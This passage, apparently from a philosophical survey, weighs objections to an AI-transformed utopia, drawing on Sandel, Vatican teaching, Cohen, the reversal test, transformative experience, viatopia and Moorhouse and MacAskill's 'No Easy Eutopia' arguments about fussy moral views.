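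Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* faults Bostrom for never exploring how anything other than humans would fare, and says that any humans who live to see such a world will have changed. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer regrets that Bostrom's book includes several short stories but none set in its utopia, though he isn't sure he could write one himself about people whose lives looked both happy and meaningful from outside. Failing to imagine a good life there is weak evidence that none is possible, but it leaves Bostrom's optimism supported only by a list of what such a life might contain.

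### Life as a gift, and human dignity

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people who try to redesign themselves or their children lose the sense of life as a gift. He means the sense that life is not wholly our own doing or wholly ours to use as we please, and he thinks people without religious faith can feel this too. Parents show this sense when they love a child whose traits they did not choose. Sandel calls their attitude "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he takes from the theologian William F. May.

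Sandel thinks mastery would also change how people treat one another, because they would become responsible for traits that are now a matter of luck. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might also blame him for being too short. Solidarity could suffer too. People share the cost of illness through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If everyone could find out from genetic tests, people who expected to stay healthy might drop their insurance. Successful people who had designed their own talents would have less reason to think they owe anything to the unlucky.

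Critics reply that much of what life gives us is terrible, including cystic fibrosis and dementia. Sandel accepts medicine because he thinks healing restores natural abilities without overriding them. The line between restoring and overriding would be hard to draw if treatment let people live to 150, because someone would have to decide whether ageing is a disease. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that people who seek an improvement may want the good it brings without caring about mastery for its own sake. Solidarity may not depend on people being ignorant of their health risks, because a government can require healthy people to stay in the insurance scheme.

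The Catholic Church gives a religious basis for the idea of life as a gift. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, states that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills or achievements, so an unconscious person has the same dignity as anyone else. On this view, people need not fear that superintelligence would make them worthless, even if it outdid them at everything.

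The Vatican nevertheless thinks people would lose a great deal if machines replaced their work. It describes work as a way to grow as a person, build relationships and share responsibility for the world, and says that replacing ever more of it "would be detrimental to humanity". This is compatible with its view of dignity, since something can be good for people without being the source of their worth. One reply is that many jobs are dull or dangerous, and that retired people find growth and responsibility in caring for others or volunteering. This reply works well for shallow redundancy, but under deep redundancy unpaid care might no longer be useful either.

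The note raises two further objections that would still apply if the problem of work were solved. One is that people may look to AI for a meaning they can find only in God, and so end up worshipping something they made. The other is that transhumanists, who hope to overcome biological limits, treat the body as an obstacle when it is part of who a person is. The Vatican's basic question about progress is whether people become "truly better", which includes being more responsible and more willing to help those in need.

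On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, on protecting the human person in the age of AI (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Presenting the letter, Cardinal Fernandez (2026), who heads the Church's doctrine office, said that gratitude for new medical care was "beyond question". He objected that transhumanism makes overcoming every limit its highest ideal.

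People who don't believe in God can reject the Vatican's reasons, though many of them share its conclusion that a person's worth doesn't depend on ability. They may find the warning about worship harder to accept, since asking an AI for advice about life doesn't necessarily mean worshipping it. They can also want to overcome a limit without despising the body, as people who wear glasses do.

### Cohen on keeping what exists

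G. A. Cohen was a Marxist, but in his essay "Rescuing Conservatism" he defended a bias in favour of existing things that have value. Someone who only wants as much value in the world as possible will destroy a good thing whenever something slightly better can take its place. Cohen thought this treats valuable things as mere containers for value. If we value an old building or a language, we have a reason to keep *that* building or language, and a slightly better one doesn't make up for its loss.

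Suppose an ancient forest is worth 10 and engineers could replace it with a designed landscape worth 11. A maximiser would replace the forest, but Cohen would keep it. He might accept a replacement worth 50, since he was defending a bias towards keeping what exists, not an absolute ban on replacing it. He also limited the bias to things that are good in themselves, so it is no reason to preserve injustice or disease.

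His view also applies to successionism. If humanity is valuable and already exists, that is a reason to keep it even if AI minds would be somewhat better. This reason doesn't assume that humans matter more because of their species. A successionist could answer that the successors would be far better, as in the happy succession described earlier.

Bostrom has little sympathy for preserving nature as it is. In a footnote quoted in *Book review*, he imagines an advanced civilisation arriving on Earth and announcing that the most important thing is to preserve the ecosystem, including its predators. The example is somewhat persuasive, because most people would want the visitors to help the victims. But Cohen could agree, since he did not want to conserve suffering, and still regret losing the animals themselves.

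Another reply is that Cohen's bias may be ordinary attachment to the familiar. People can use the *reversal test* to look for such attachment, by considering whether they would also resist a change in the opposite direction. And every building we now treasure replaced something. Cohen can accept this, because the people who lost the earlier thing may have had a reason to regret it, even if we are glad of what replaced it.

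### Suffering that happiness can't outweigh

Some people doubt that success would bring a good future, because of what that future might contain. Tomasik (2017), who writes about reducing suffering, guesses that the future would probably not be a utopia even if it were still governed by human values of some kind.

His first reason is that human values conflict. Some people would want to create their own simulated worlds, perhaps with wild animals that kill one another, and the simulated prey might really suffer. Forbidding this would take away a freedom some people consider essential. Some would think it terrible to lock in any set of values, while others would fear that the values they care about would erode without lock-in.

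Tomasik also doubts that abundance would end conflict, because people with enough to eat still bully and envy one another. He doesn't expect scarcity to disappear either, because some wants have no limit. A utilitarian might want to turn all available matter into happy minds, and an egoist might want endless copies of himself. A compromise might be the best hope, but he expects whoever holds the most power when advanced AI arrives to dominate the compromise.

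Tomasik admits that he hasn't thought about the subject in great depth, and his strongest argument, by his own account, is only a rule of thumb that everything so far has turned out to have flaws. That is good evidence against a perfect future, but much weaker evidence about whether a flawed future could be far better than the present, as a society with modern medicine is better than one without it. Flaws matter more to people who think some suffering is so bad that nothing can make up for it.

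On the strict version of this view, no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), a city owes its happiness to the misery of one child in a cellar. Proponents of the strict view point out that the citizens' joy does nothing for the child. They often add that a happy person who never comes to exist misses nothing, whereas someone in agony urgently needs the agony to stop. On this view, a transformed world with a trillion blissful minds and one tortured mind would be worse than a world with no minds at all.

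That last conclusion is the main objection to the view. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If only preventing suffering matters, the ruler ought to use it. The strict view seems to imply the same, because some people will always suffer terribly if life goes on. Its defenders can reply that killing is wrong even when it leads to a better outcome, or that any real attempt would probably fail and cause more suffering. These replies may explain why nobody should use the weapon, but the view still implies that an empty world would be better than ours, or than a nearly perfect one, which most people find impossible to believe.

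It is also hard to say where "extreme" suffering begins on the strict view. Suppose one person in agony is less bad than a thousand people in very slightly milder pain, and that the same holds at each step down. After enough steps, the agony is less bad than a huge number of mild headaches. If happiness can outweigh the headaches, it can outweigh the agony too. To avoid this conclusion, a defender must claim that at some step a tiny difference in intensity matters more than any number of people.

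### Which transformed worlds the objections rule out

A country could use AI to cure disease but stop short of building machines that outdo people at everything. Its citizens could live as long as they liked but wouldn't have to live forever, so Williams's argument doesn't count against it. Nozick would have no objection, because they would spend their time on real projects with real friends. Sandel would have few, because they would edit children's genes only to prevent illness. The Vatican could approve if the citizens kept meaningful work and didn't treat AI as a god. So these four objections apply only to some forms of transformation, including some that many optimists hope for.

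The purpose problem is harder to design around because it arises in any world where machines can do everything better, however fairly people govern it. Citizens could agree to leave the machines switched off, but their effort would then be like climbing a mountain when a helicopter could fly them up. It would be chosen and perhaps worthwhile, but no longer necessary. Only a society that stopped well short of superintelligence would avoid the problem entirely.

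People who hold the strict view about suffering could favour or oppose a transformation by advanced AI. The present world also contains extreme suffering, so their answer would depend on which future would contain less. If the transformation cut the number of people in agony from 100 million to one million, they would favour it but still not call the result good. They would oppose it if it filled computers with billions of suffering minds, however happy everyone else became.

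Cohen's argument gives a reason against every transformation, because each would destroy some skills, places or ways of life that people rightly value. But other reasons can outweigh this one. The parents of a child with an incurable disease could fully appreciate what would be lost and still want the transformation to go ahead.

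## Whose standard should judge a transformed world

Two people can agree on every fact about a transformed world and still disagree about whether it is good, because they judge it by different people's values. Suppose engineers change human psychology so that nobody wants privacy or solitude any more. Homes have glass walls, and anyone can look up where anyone else is and what they wrote that morning. In honest surveys, almost everyone reports being content.

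Most people alive today, judging by their current values, would be appalled by a world without privacy. Its inhabitants approve of it, and may pity their ancestors for spending so much effort hiding from one another. Philosophers often appeal to a third judge, people of today after *ideal reflection*, who know all the relevant facts, reason without mistakes and have as long as they need. Their verdict would depend on why they value privacy. If they value it only as protection against shame and gossip, they might conclude that people who feel no shame can do without it. If they think people need time unobserved to form opinions their neighbours dislike, they will conclude that the inhabitants have lost something important and can no longer miss it.

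There is some reason to consult all three judges. People today will decide whether to go ahead, people who had reflected would make fewer mistakes, and the inhabitants have to live with the result. If all of them must approve before a future counts as *good by every standard*, the world without privacy fails. Familiarity may explain both why people today object to that world and why its inhabitants approve of it, so defenders and critics can each discount the judgment that goes against them.

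### Choices that change the person choosing

In the philosopher L. A. Paul's *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Dracula offers you one chance to become a vampire. A friend who has already accepted tells you that drinking blood once seemed disgusting to him too, that you have to become a vampire to understand its value, and that he is sure you will be very happy. Paul asks how you could make this choice rationally.

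Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned from a description, and also changes what they care about most. Tasting durian for the first time, an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, teaches you something you couldn't have imagined, but it probably won't change your values. Having a child often does both. The usual advice for a big decision is to picture each possible future, estimate how good it would be for you, and weigh that by how likely it is. Paul argues that this advice fails for transformative choices because you can't picture the life you would be choosing, and the person living it may not share your present preferences.

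Someone who imagines moving into a glass house imagines still wanting curtains. She can imagine hating being watched, but she may be unable to imagine not caring.

This problem affects only judgments that depend on what a life would feel like. A critic of the world without privacy could argue that its government would spot every dissenter before she found an ally. That claim is about power, and people can assess it without knowing how the inhabitants feel.

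Paul's own solution is to decide whether you want to discover who you would become. You could become a parent for that reason, without pretending to know whether you would enjoy it. This seems reasonable for a person taking a chance with her own life, but if a generation altered its descendants to make such a discovery, the descendants would bear the risk. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks whether it is wrong to cause someone else to have a transformative experience, and whether it is wrong to prevent one. It points out that transformation isn't always for the better, since war makes some people kinder and others more callous.

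A transformation can also happen without anyone deciding on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance or having coffee together doesn't transform anyone, but a few years of such steps can. Privacy could disappear in the same way. Parents might track their children's phones, and children who grew up with this might see little harm in letting employers do the same. People would judge each step by values they had partly acquired from the previous one, and nobody would ever face the choice as a whole.

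### What the inhabitants' contentment can prove

*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people form in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can't get more. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster charged that such preferences are not autonomous, according to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*. The economist Amartya Sen worried about what they conceal. Nebel (2015) discusses Sen's examples in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, including a "hopeless beggar" and a "dominated housewife" whose wishes have shrunk to fit their situations. If we ask such people how satisfied they are, we may conclude that little is wrong.

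Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum therefore consider both what people value and what they have reason to value, as *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* explains. That helps the housewife, but someone has to judge what she has reason to value, and anyone making that judgment for the world without privacy would need a view about privacy.

Contentment is weak evidence that a world is good, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose you think the world without privacy is equally likely to be good or bad. If its inhabitants simply grew up there, they might have a 90% chance of approving of it if it was good and a 60% chance if it was bad. Their approval should then raise your confidence that it is good from 50% to 60%, while their disapproval should lower it to 20%, so disapproval would be stronger evidence than approval. But if the engineers kept adjusting people until they approved,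 they would approve whether the world was good or bad, and their approval should leave your confidence at 50%.

Adapting to circumstances is often sensible. Nussbaum gives the example of a short child who dreams of becoming the world's best basketball player and would be better off with another dream. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that we can tell which ones are by asking how the person herself appraises them. To apply this test, we could tell the inhabitants exactly how the engineers removed their wish for privacy and ask whether they are glad. But engineers who can remove the wish can probably also make people glad to have lost it.

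A better witness would be someone who had lived both ways, perhaps by spending a year on a drug that restored the wish for privacy, but even this might not settle the matter. Nebel describes a model by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which preferences depend on a person's starting point. People with privacy prefer to keep it, and people without it prefer to do without. This isn't contradictory, because nobody holds both preferences at once. If everyone who took the drug wanted to stay on it, and everyone who stopped was content to stay off, we would have learned how attached people are to their condition, but not which condition is better.

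Nebel also distinguishes whether a preference is good to have from whether the thing preferred is good. Once privacy has gone, people may well be better off not wanting it, but that doesn't make its absence good. He does think that a person's actual attitudes can help determine which life is better for that person. As a philosopher with little athletic ambition, he doubts that he should ignore his attachment to his own life when judging whether a great basketball player's life would be better for him. By the same reasoning, building brick walls around the inhabitants might not benefit them. Their standard carries more weight when we ask how to treat them than when we ask whether to create people like them.

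### The reversal test

People today grew up with walls and curtains, so their disgust at the glass houses could also be an adaptation. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, look for *status quo bias*, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. They cite a survey that offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of reliability and price. Some of these customers already had a much more reliable supply than others. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, unreliable service that the other group had. Among the customers with an unreliable supply, 58% chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the first group's reliable service.

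The test works on any quantity that could go up or down, and Bostrom and Ord apply it to human intelligence.

1. Take a change that someone thinks would make things worse overall, such as a safe treatment that raised everyone's intelligence.
2. Ask her about the opposite change, a safe treatment that lowered it.
3. If she thinks that would be worse too, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
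4. If she has no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind it is that a quantity with many possible values usually has only a few that are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if we were at one of those few, so anyone who thinks we are should explain why.

There is often a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. The United States might be better off with metric units but still not find it worth switching. A change might also carry a small chance of great harm. Bostrom and Ord don't think reasons like these justify opposing higher intelligence, and they offer a second test that takes them all into account. In this *double reversal test*, a poison in the water is about to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent treatment can raise intelligence just enough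 to cancel the damage. Surely people should take the treatment. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and unless someone intervenes, everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent that. Letting the poison disappear has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned, so enhancing them must be good too.

Neither test shows much against the critics when applied to privacy. Some will say it would be better for people to want more privacy than they do now, because they think we already give too much away. They pass the test, as Bostrom and Ord say Michael Sandel may, since he seems to think parents already have too much control over their children's traits. Others will say that people who want too little privacy are exposed and people who want too much are lonely. That is a fair reason to expect the best level to be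 somewhere in the middle, but not to expect it to be exactly where it is today.

As an example of a double reversal, suppose a pollutant makes everyone crave solitude and a permanent treatment brings the craving back to normal. When the pollutant clears, treated people will want less privacy than we do. Many of us would ask doctors to undo the treatment, and that request is not absurd in the way that poisoning the water is. Bostrom and Ord reach a similar conclusion about height. If everyone became four inches taller, clothes and buildings would no longer fit and nobody would gain much, so people could reasonably prefer to stay as they are.

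Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of parameter values is more likely than a narrow one to include a peak. Removing a wish altogether is a very large change, and a transformed world would involve many such changes at once.

### Transition costs and attachment

Someone who opposes a change because the transition would be difficult can still admit that the new arrangement would be better if we already had it. Bostrom and Ord point out that these difficulties are usually temporary, while the benefits may be permanent. For example, schools would have to rewrite their lessons if children became cleverer, but they already rewrite them for trivial reasons.

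Attachment is a different kind of reason, because the loss would still matter after the transition. On Cohen's view that existing things of value deserve some favour, a preference for the present can be rational. Nebel uses this view to offer what he calls a "partial" rescue of people who fail the reversal test. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job still has reason to wish that he had kept his first children. The rescue is partial because other reasons can outweigh this one, and it doesn't extend to mere conventions. If a genie could switch Britain to driving on the right without cost or confusion, the fact that people drive on the left now would be no reason to refuse.

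*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. This does weaken the principle's intuitive support, for the same reason that the inhabitants' contentment is weak evidence. We would probably feel attached to our world whether or not it deserved it. Still, it's hard to believe that Job is making a mistake. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests instead that our innate preference for the familiar may have some lasting adaptive value. It may, but Bostrom and Ord give the taste for sweet food as an example of an instinct that was once useful and now does harm.

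### Goods that nobody can picture

So far, we have been able to describe the disputed world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes *concrete* utopias, which people imagine in specific and familiar terms, from *sublime* ones, which are meant to exceed our understanding. A friend of his hopes to spend utopia sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games. Anyone can see what is good about that, even if they would prefer something else.

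Carlsmith objects that concrete utopias are too small. He borrows an example from Bostrom, in which great apes debate whether to evolve into humans and list unlimited bananas among the advantages. The apes are right about the bananas, but they have missed nearly everything that makes human life worth having. A sublime utopia avoids this mistake by leaving out the details, but it may then leave people with nothing to want. Carlsmith compares the hope of seeing one's family again in heaven with the hope of eternal union with God. The second is less parochial but also further from what most people care about.

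In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), a future being who calls itself "one of your possible futures" tells a present-day human how good its life is, hoping the reader will choose that life. Even if the letter is entirely truthful, its reader is in much the same position as someone whose friend has become a vampire and recommends it. In both cases, the change may have altered the standards by which the one recommending it judges their life.

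Carlsmith thinks we still have some grounds for trust. In moments of great love, joy or beauty, people discover that life can be far better than it usually is, and afterwards they struggle to remember how good it was. We have no reason to think that even the best of these moments are the best possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, nowhere near the physical limits. Small changes in brain chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels. Carlsmith expects that a sublime utopia would look alien to us, but that we would recognise it as ours if we fully understood it. He allows that he could be wrong, because human values may be too narrow to include anything so different.

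This is a decent argument that there are goods we can't picture. It gives much less reason to believe anyone who claims to know how to reach one, since a fraud or a fanatic could describe their plan in the same terms. It also assumes that whatever makes our best moments good stays good in much larger amounts, which isn't true of solitude, for instance.

Bostrom and Ord make a similar point with a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, who debate whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature or humour. We find the example persuasive, but we live in the world that the tribe was debating. A member of the tribe might have cared more that no *Australopithecus* would be left.

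People could more reasonably trust such a good if they approached it in stages, with volunteers going a little further and reporting back while others stayed where they were. Carlsmith thinks a much wiser and safer species than ours should work out the details. For now, he would protect the possibility of utopia without trying to design one.

### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that although he is a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. He proposes that people put off choosing a final state until they have reached a condition from which they could choose well.

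William MacAskill and Toby Ord earlier recommended a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good life is and which society would flourish most. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats this as one version of *viatopia*, meaning any intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that future turns out to be. Society can work towards such a state before it knows what the ideal future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still get a good education.

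MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Past generations were confident in ideals that now mostly look terrible. He also contrasts it with *protopianism*, the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this is not enough when many huge problems arrive together, because it doesn't help people decide whether to speed AI up to get cures or slow it down for safety.

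His provisional list of ingredients starts with things that would help a society whatever its aims, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. He adds that a society should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

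Someone who took this approach to the glass houses would ask whether their residents could still find out that they had made a mistake. If nobody is ever alone with an unpopular thought, fewer people may develop one, and the society would lose critics it might need. That is a reason not to alter everyone, and it doesn't depend on how people today feel about privacy. It would not be an objection to altering a town of volunteers who could change back.

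The long reflection is meant to turn real people into something like the ideally reflective judge. But such judges might reach different verdicts. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Better Futures* that people start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting, so they could disagree even if superintelligent advisers corrected all their errors. Much of today's moral agreement concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health. Once people can pursue their ultimate aims directly, they may find they agree on less. Some may also have no interest in acting on what they learn.

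### Is the procedure good without conditions?

Viatopia is not good by every standard, even though it gives every standard a chance to win. A believer who is certain that scripture already describes the right way to live would see nothing to gain from a few centuries of debate, which might argue her grandchildren out of the truth. Someone who prizes a simple life could deny that abundance and powerful technology are useful for every goal. Letting the better arguments win also requires a standard for which arguments are better.

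A transformed world would also not be *good in every form*. One company could control the AIs that help everyone reflect, and steer people without lying by choosing which considerations the AIs mention first. Conscious AIs might outnumber humans and have no say. Either society could still have open debate, low risk and great wealth.

Viatopia is a waystation that gets most of its value from where it leads, so it is not obviously *good in itself* either. Living in a safe and free society with time to think would be worth something even if the thinking led nowhere, but viatopia's supporters usually claim much more than that. They also need some idea of the destination to know that they are on track. Their best answer is that peace, knowledge and open options help with most destinations that people have seriously proposed. That would give viatopia the advantage of being acceptable on more views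 than any particular utopia is, though still not on every view.

Somebody would also have to decide when the reflection was over. If a simple majority could end it, 51% of people could vote to remove everyone's wish for privacy, and no minority would be left to object. If a small minority could block any permanent decision, the reflection might never end, and people would have unintentionally chosen endless reflection as their final state.

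## How much an abundant world could still fall short

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a world could escape every familiar disaster, delight the people in it, and still have only a small part of the value that was within reach. This supports people who would put off choosing a final state, because they assume that the choice matters a great deal. If nearly every rich, free and peaceful world were about as good as the best one, they could stop deliberating and enjoy whichever they reached first.

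### Measuring futures by gambles on extinction

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare every future with the *best feasible future*, which they define as the 99.99th percentile of how good the future could turn out to be. A *mostly-great* future has at least 50% of the best feasible future's value, and a *eutopia* has at least 90%.

They define these percentages on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, and place other futures on it by comparing them with gambles. If you think a guaranteed future would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, you value that guaranteed future at 0.3. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. On this scale, that gamble is better than any guaranteed future that isn't mostly great, however pleasant it would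 be to live there.

The scale only works for views on which every pair of gambles can be ranked consistently. Someone who thinks we can't compare a world of great art with a world of great friendships can't assign them numbers on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside, though they don't call them unreasonable. They also distinguish how good a gamble is from whether it is permissible to take it. You could think the 60–40 gamble is better than a guaranteed future and still think it very wrong to impose the risk on other people.

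### What common-sense utopia could hide

"No Easy Eutopia" uses a test case called *common-sense utopia*. In this world, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. They are all wonderfully happy and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science advances without endangering anyone, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and digital minds hardly suffer. An easygoing liberal, who mainly wants people to live as they choose, would call this world at least mostly great.

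Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it, partly because of history. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Today tens of billions of farm animals live in misery every year, which may cancel most or all of what humans have gained in welfare. So a society can overlook a huge moral failure. But common-sense utopia is free of these failures by definition, so the argument works only if other flaws would survive wealth, freedom and kindness.

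An abundant world could fall short by having too few people. On the *total view* in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A hundred billion people are very few compared with the number who could live across a galaxy, so on this view a common-sense utopia that stayed small would miss out on almost all the value it could have had, though nobody living there would notice. *Variable-value views* combine the total with the average, so a smaller population with better lives can be more valuable. On *critical-level views*, only wellbeing above a certain level counts in a population's favour, and any shortfall counts against it.

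The total view and the critical-level view can disagree about whether a happy future is good at all. Suppose a contented year is worth 1 and the critical level is 10 per life. On the critical-level view, someone who lives for 100 contented years adds 100 − 10 = 90, while a hundred digital minds that each run for one contented year add 100 × (1 − 10) = −900. On the total view, both cases add 100.

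People in common-sense utopia might also own digital minds as they now own software. Even if these minds didn't suffer, they might be much worse off than they could have been, and owning them might be wrong however much they enjoyed their work. Giving them full rights could also be a mistake, because they could multiply quickly and soon outvote humans. That would be a disaster on the view that human values have special importance.

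An abundant civilisation could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. According to *hedonism*, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. According to *preference-satisfaction* theories, a life goes well if the person gets what they want. *Objective-list* theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. Health and education help people on all three theories, but a civilisation that could design minds would have to choose between the theories. It could create "happiness machines", which feel bliss but never learn or decide anything. A universe full of them would lack almost everything of value if an objective-list theory is true. But if hedonism is true, a universe of scholars and friends would waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

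Finally, the first people to settle other star systems might keep them forever, because defending a star system may be easier than attacking it. If people could claim whatever they reached first, a few might end up owning nearly everything. Equal shares would avoid that, but some shares would go to people who wasted them. An environmentalist might want to leave most of space untouched, which would look like a terrible loss to anyone who prefers a planet of flourishing lives to bare rock.

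Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, but they argue that often no choice would turn out great on most reasonable views. If so, a common-sense utopia might be decent by nearly every standard but close to the best by very few.

### Multiplying the flaws

To explain how one error could ruin an otherwise splendid world, they suggest treating its value as the product of scores between 0 and 1, one for each important feature, such as happiness, freedom or diversity.

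| Scores on ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The world in the last row has the highest average and the lowest product. If the best feasible future scores close to 1, none of the three worlds is mostly great.

The paper's own version has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth only 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. On these assumptions, about six futures in a thousand would be mostly great.

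The factors are probably not independent, though. A society wise enough to get population ethics right would probably treat digital minds better too. If all five factors always had the same score, about 13% of futures would be mostly great. Some factors could instead conflict, since resources used to support more people can't also be used to improve each life.

It also isn't obvious that we should multiply the factors. Multiplying makes sense when one good is worthless without another, as a vast population is if nobody in it can feel anything. It makes less sense for art, because a happy world without art would be poorer but hardly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a flawed world to a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to average than to that of the most fortunate. The comparison illustrates how much harm one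 flaw can do, but most people in this position still have lives well worth living, whereas a score of 0.1 on one factor removes 90% of the value.

The result also depends on how we divide up the factors. Suppose a world scores 0.8 for freedom. If we replace that factor with two, freedom of speech and freedom of movement, and score each at 0.8, the world loses a fifth of its value although nothing in it has changed.

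The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction. The lowest possible product is 0, but a universe full of suffering would be far worse than an empty one. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so a world that was both miserable and unfree could come out as good. We would have to count terrible futures separately. In the five-factor version, a 3% chance of a future worth −1 would bring the expected value down to about zero. MacAskill mostly leaves such futures aside, although he personally estimates that suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. If it counts 4 times as much, a chance of less than 1% would be enough.

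These problems make the model's figures unreliable, but they don't show that common-sense utopia would achieve most of its potential value. Even if we add the factors, a single error can lose most of a world's potential value if one factor matters far more than the others.

### Are most moral views fussy?

In their other argument, which doesn't depend on multiplication, Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely (say, below 1%) unless people make a serious effort to aim for the best. They call other views *easygoing*. They argue that most plausible views are fussy, whether or not those views set a limit on how good a world can be.

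On the total view, value has no upper limit, and twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way but made poor use of the other galaxies would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

A civilization that filled every galaxy might still fall far short of the best possible future, because some uses of matter may produce far more value than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If other kinds of mind could have experiences better than any of ours, a universe of ordinarily happy people would be much less good than it could have been. The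 survey gives this only slight support, since intensity isn't the same as value and people can't reliably measure either. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves suspect Russell was exaggerating.

Some argue that a limit on the value of the whole universe would make little difference in practice, though it may seem more sensible to suppose that extra galaxies hardly matter beyond some point. The universe is probably so large, and has so many alien civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small change, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost straight, so each galaxy that humanity filled would still add about as much value as the one before.

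A low limit on the difference that *humanity* makes avoids this problem, but then it matters how we combine the good with the bad. Suppose, for example, that good equal to *x* common-sense utopias scores *x*/(1 + *x*), which never reaches 1. A single common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5 and only just counts as mostly great. Now suppose people settle all 10²² stars within reach, and one star's worth of resources goes to something as bad as common-sense utopia is good.

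If we score good and bad separately, the good comes to almost exactly 1 and the bad to −0.5, so the total is just under 0.5. One bad star among ten thousand billion billion would then keep the future from being mostly great. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before using the formula, the total stays close to 1.

Subtracting first gives an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find its other results hard to accept. Suppose the happiness in several million galaxies exactly cancelled the misery in another million, for a total of 0. Adding one common-sense utopia would raise the score to 0.5, so a single pleasant solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. And if there is no limit to how *bad* a future can be, a tiny chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so someone with this view might prefer extinction.

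Fussy views also have strange results. On the total view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical, and it's hard to see why it should count less against fussy views than the millions of galaxies count against easygoing ones. Both objections rely on our judgment at scales where we have little reason to trust it. Someone with a person-affecting view also has a simpler reason to be easygoing. Filling distant galaxies with new people does nothing for anyone now alive, so common-sense utopia could be close to the best that present people can have, unless their lives could keep getting better without limit.

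### A wonderful world that scores almost nothing

Moorhouse has conceded that this way of scoring futures may have a "missing mood". A world's joy, freedom and discoveries would be real even if a score of 0.00001 made it sound barren. Suppose that, measured from extinction, today's world is worth 1, common-sense utopia 1,000 and the best feasible future 100 million. Common-sense utopia would then score 0.00001, or 0.001% of the best feasible value, while being a thousand times as good as today's world.

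So a future with a low score can still be good. Someone who calls common-sense utopia *good in itself* can accept everything in *No Easy Eutopia*, because a thing can be good without being nearly as good as possible. But the argument does count against being content with common-sense utopia, because people who settled for it permanently when something vastly better was possible might lose more value than humanity has ever had.

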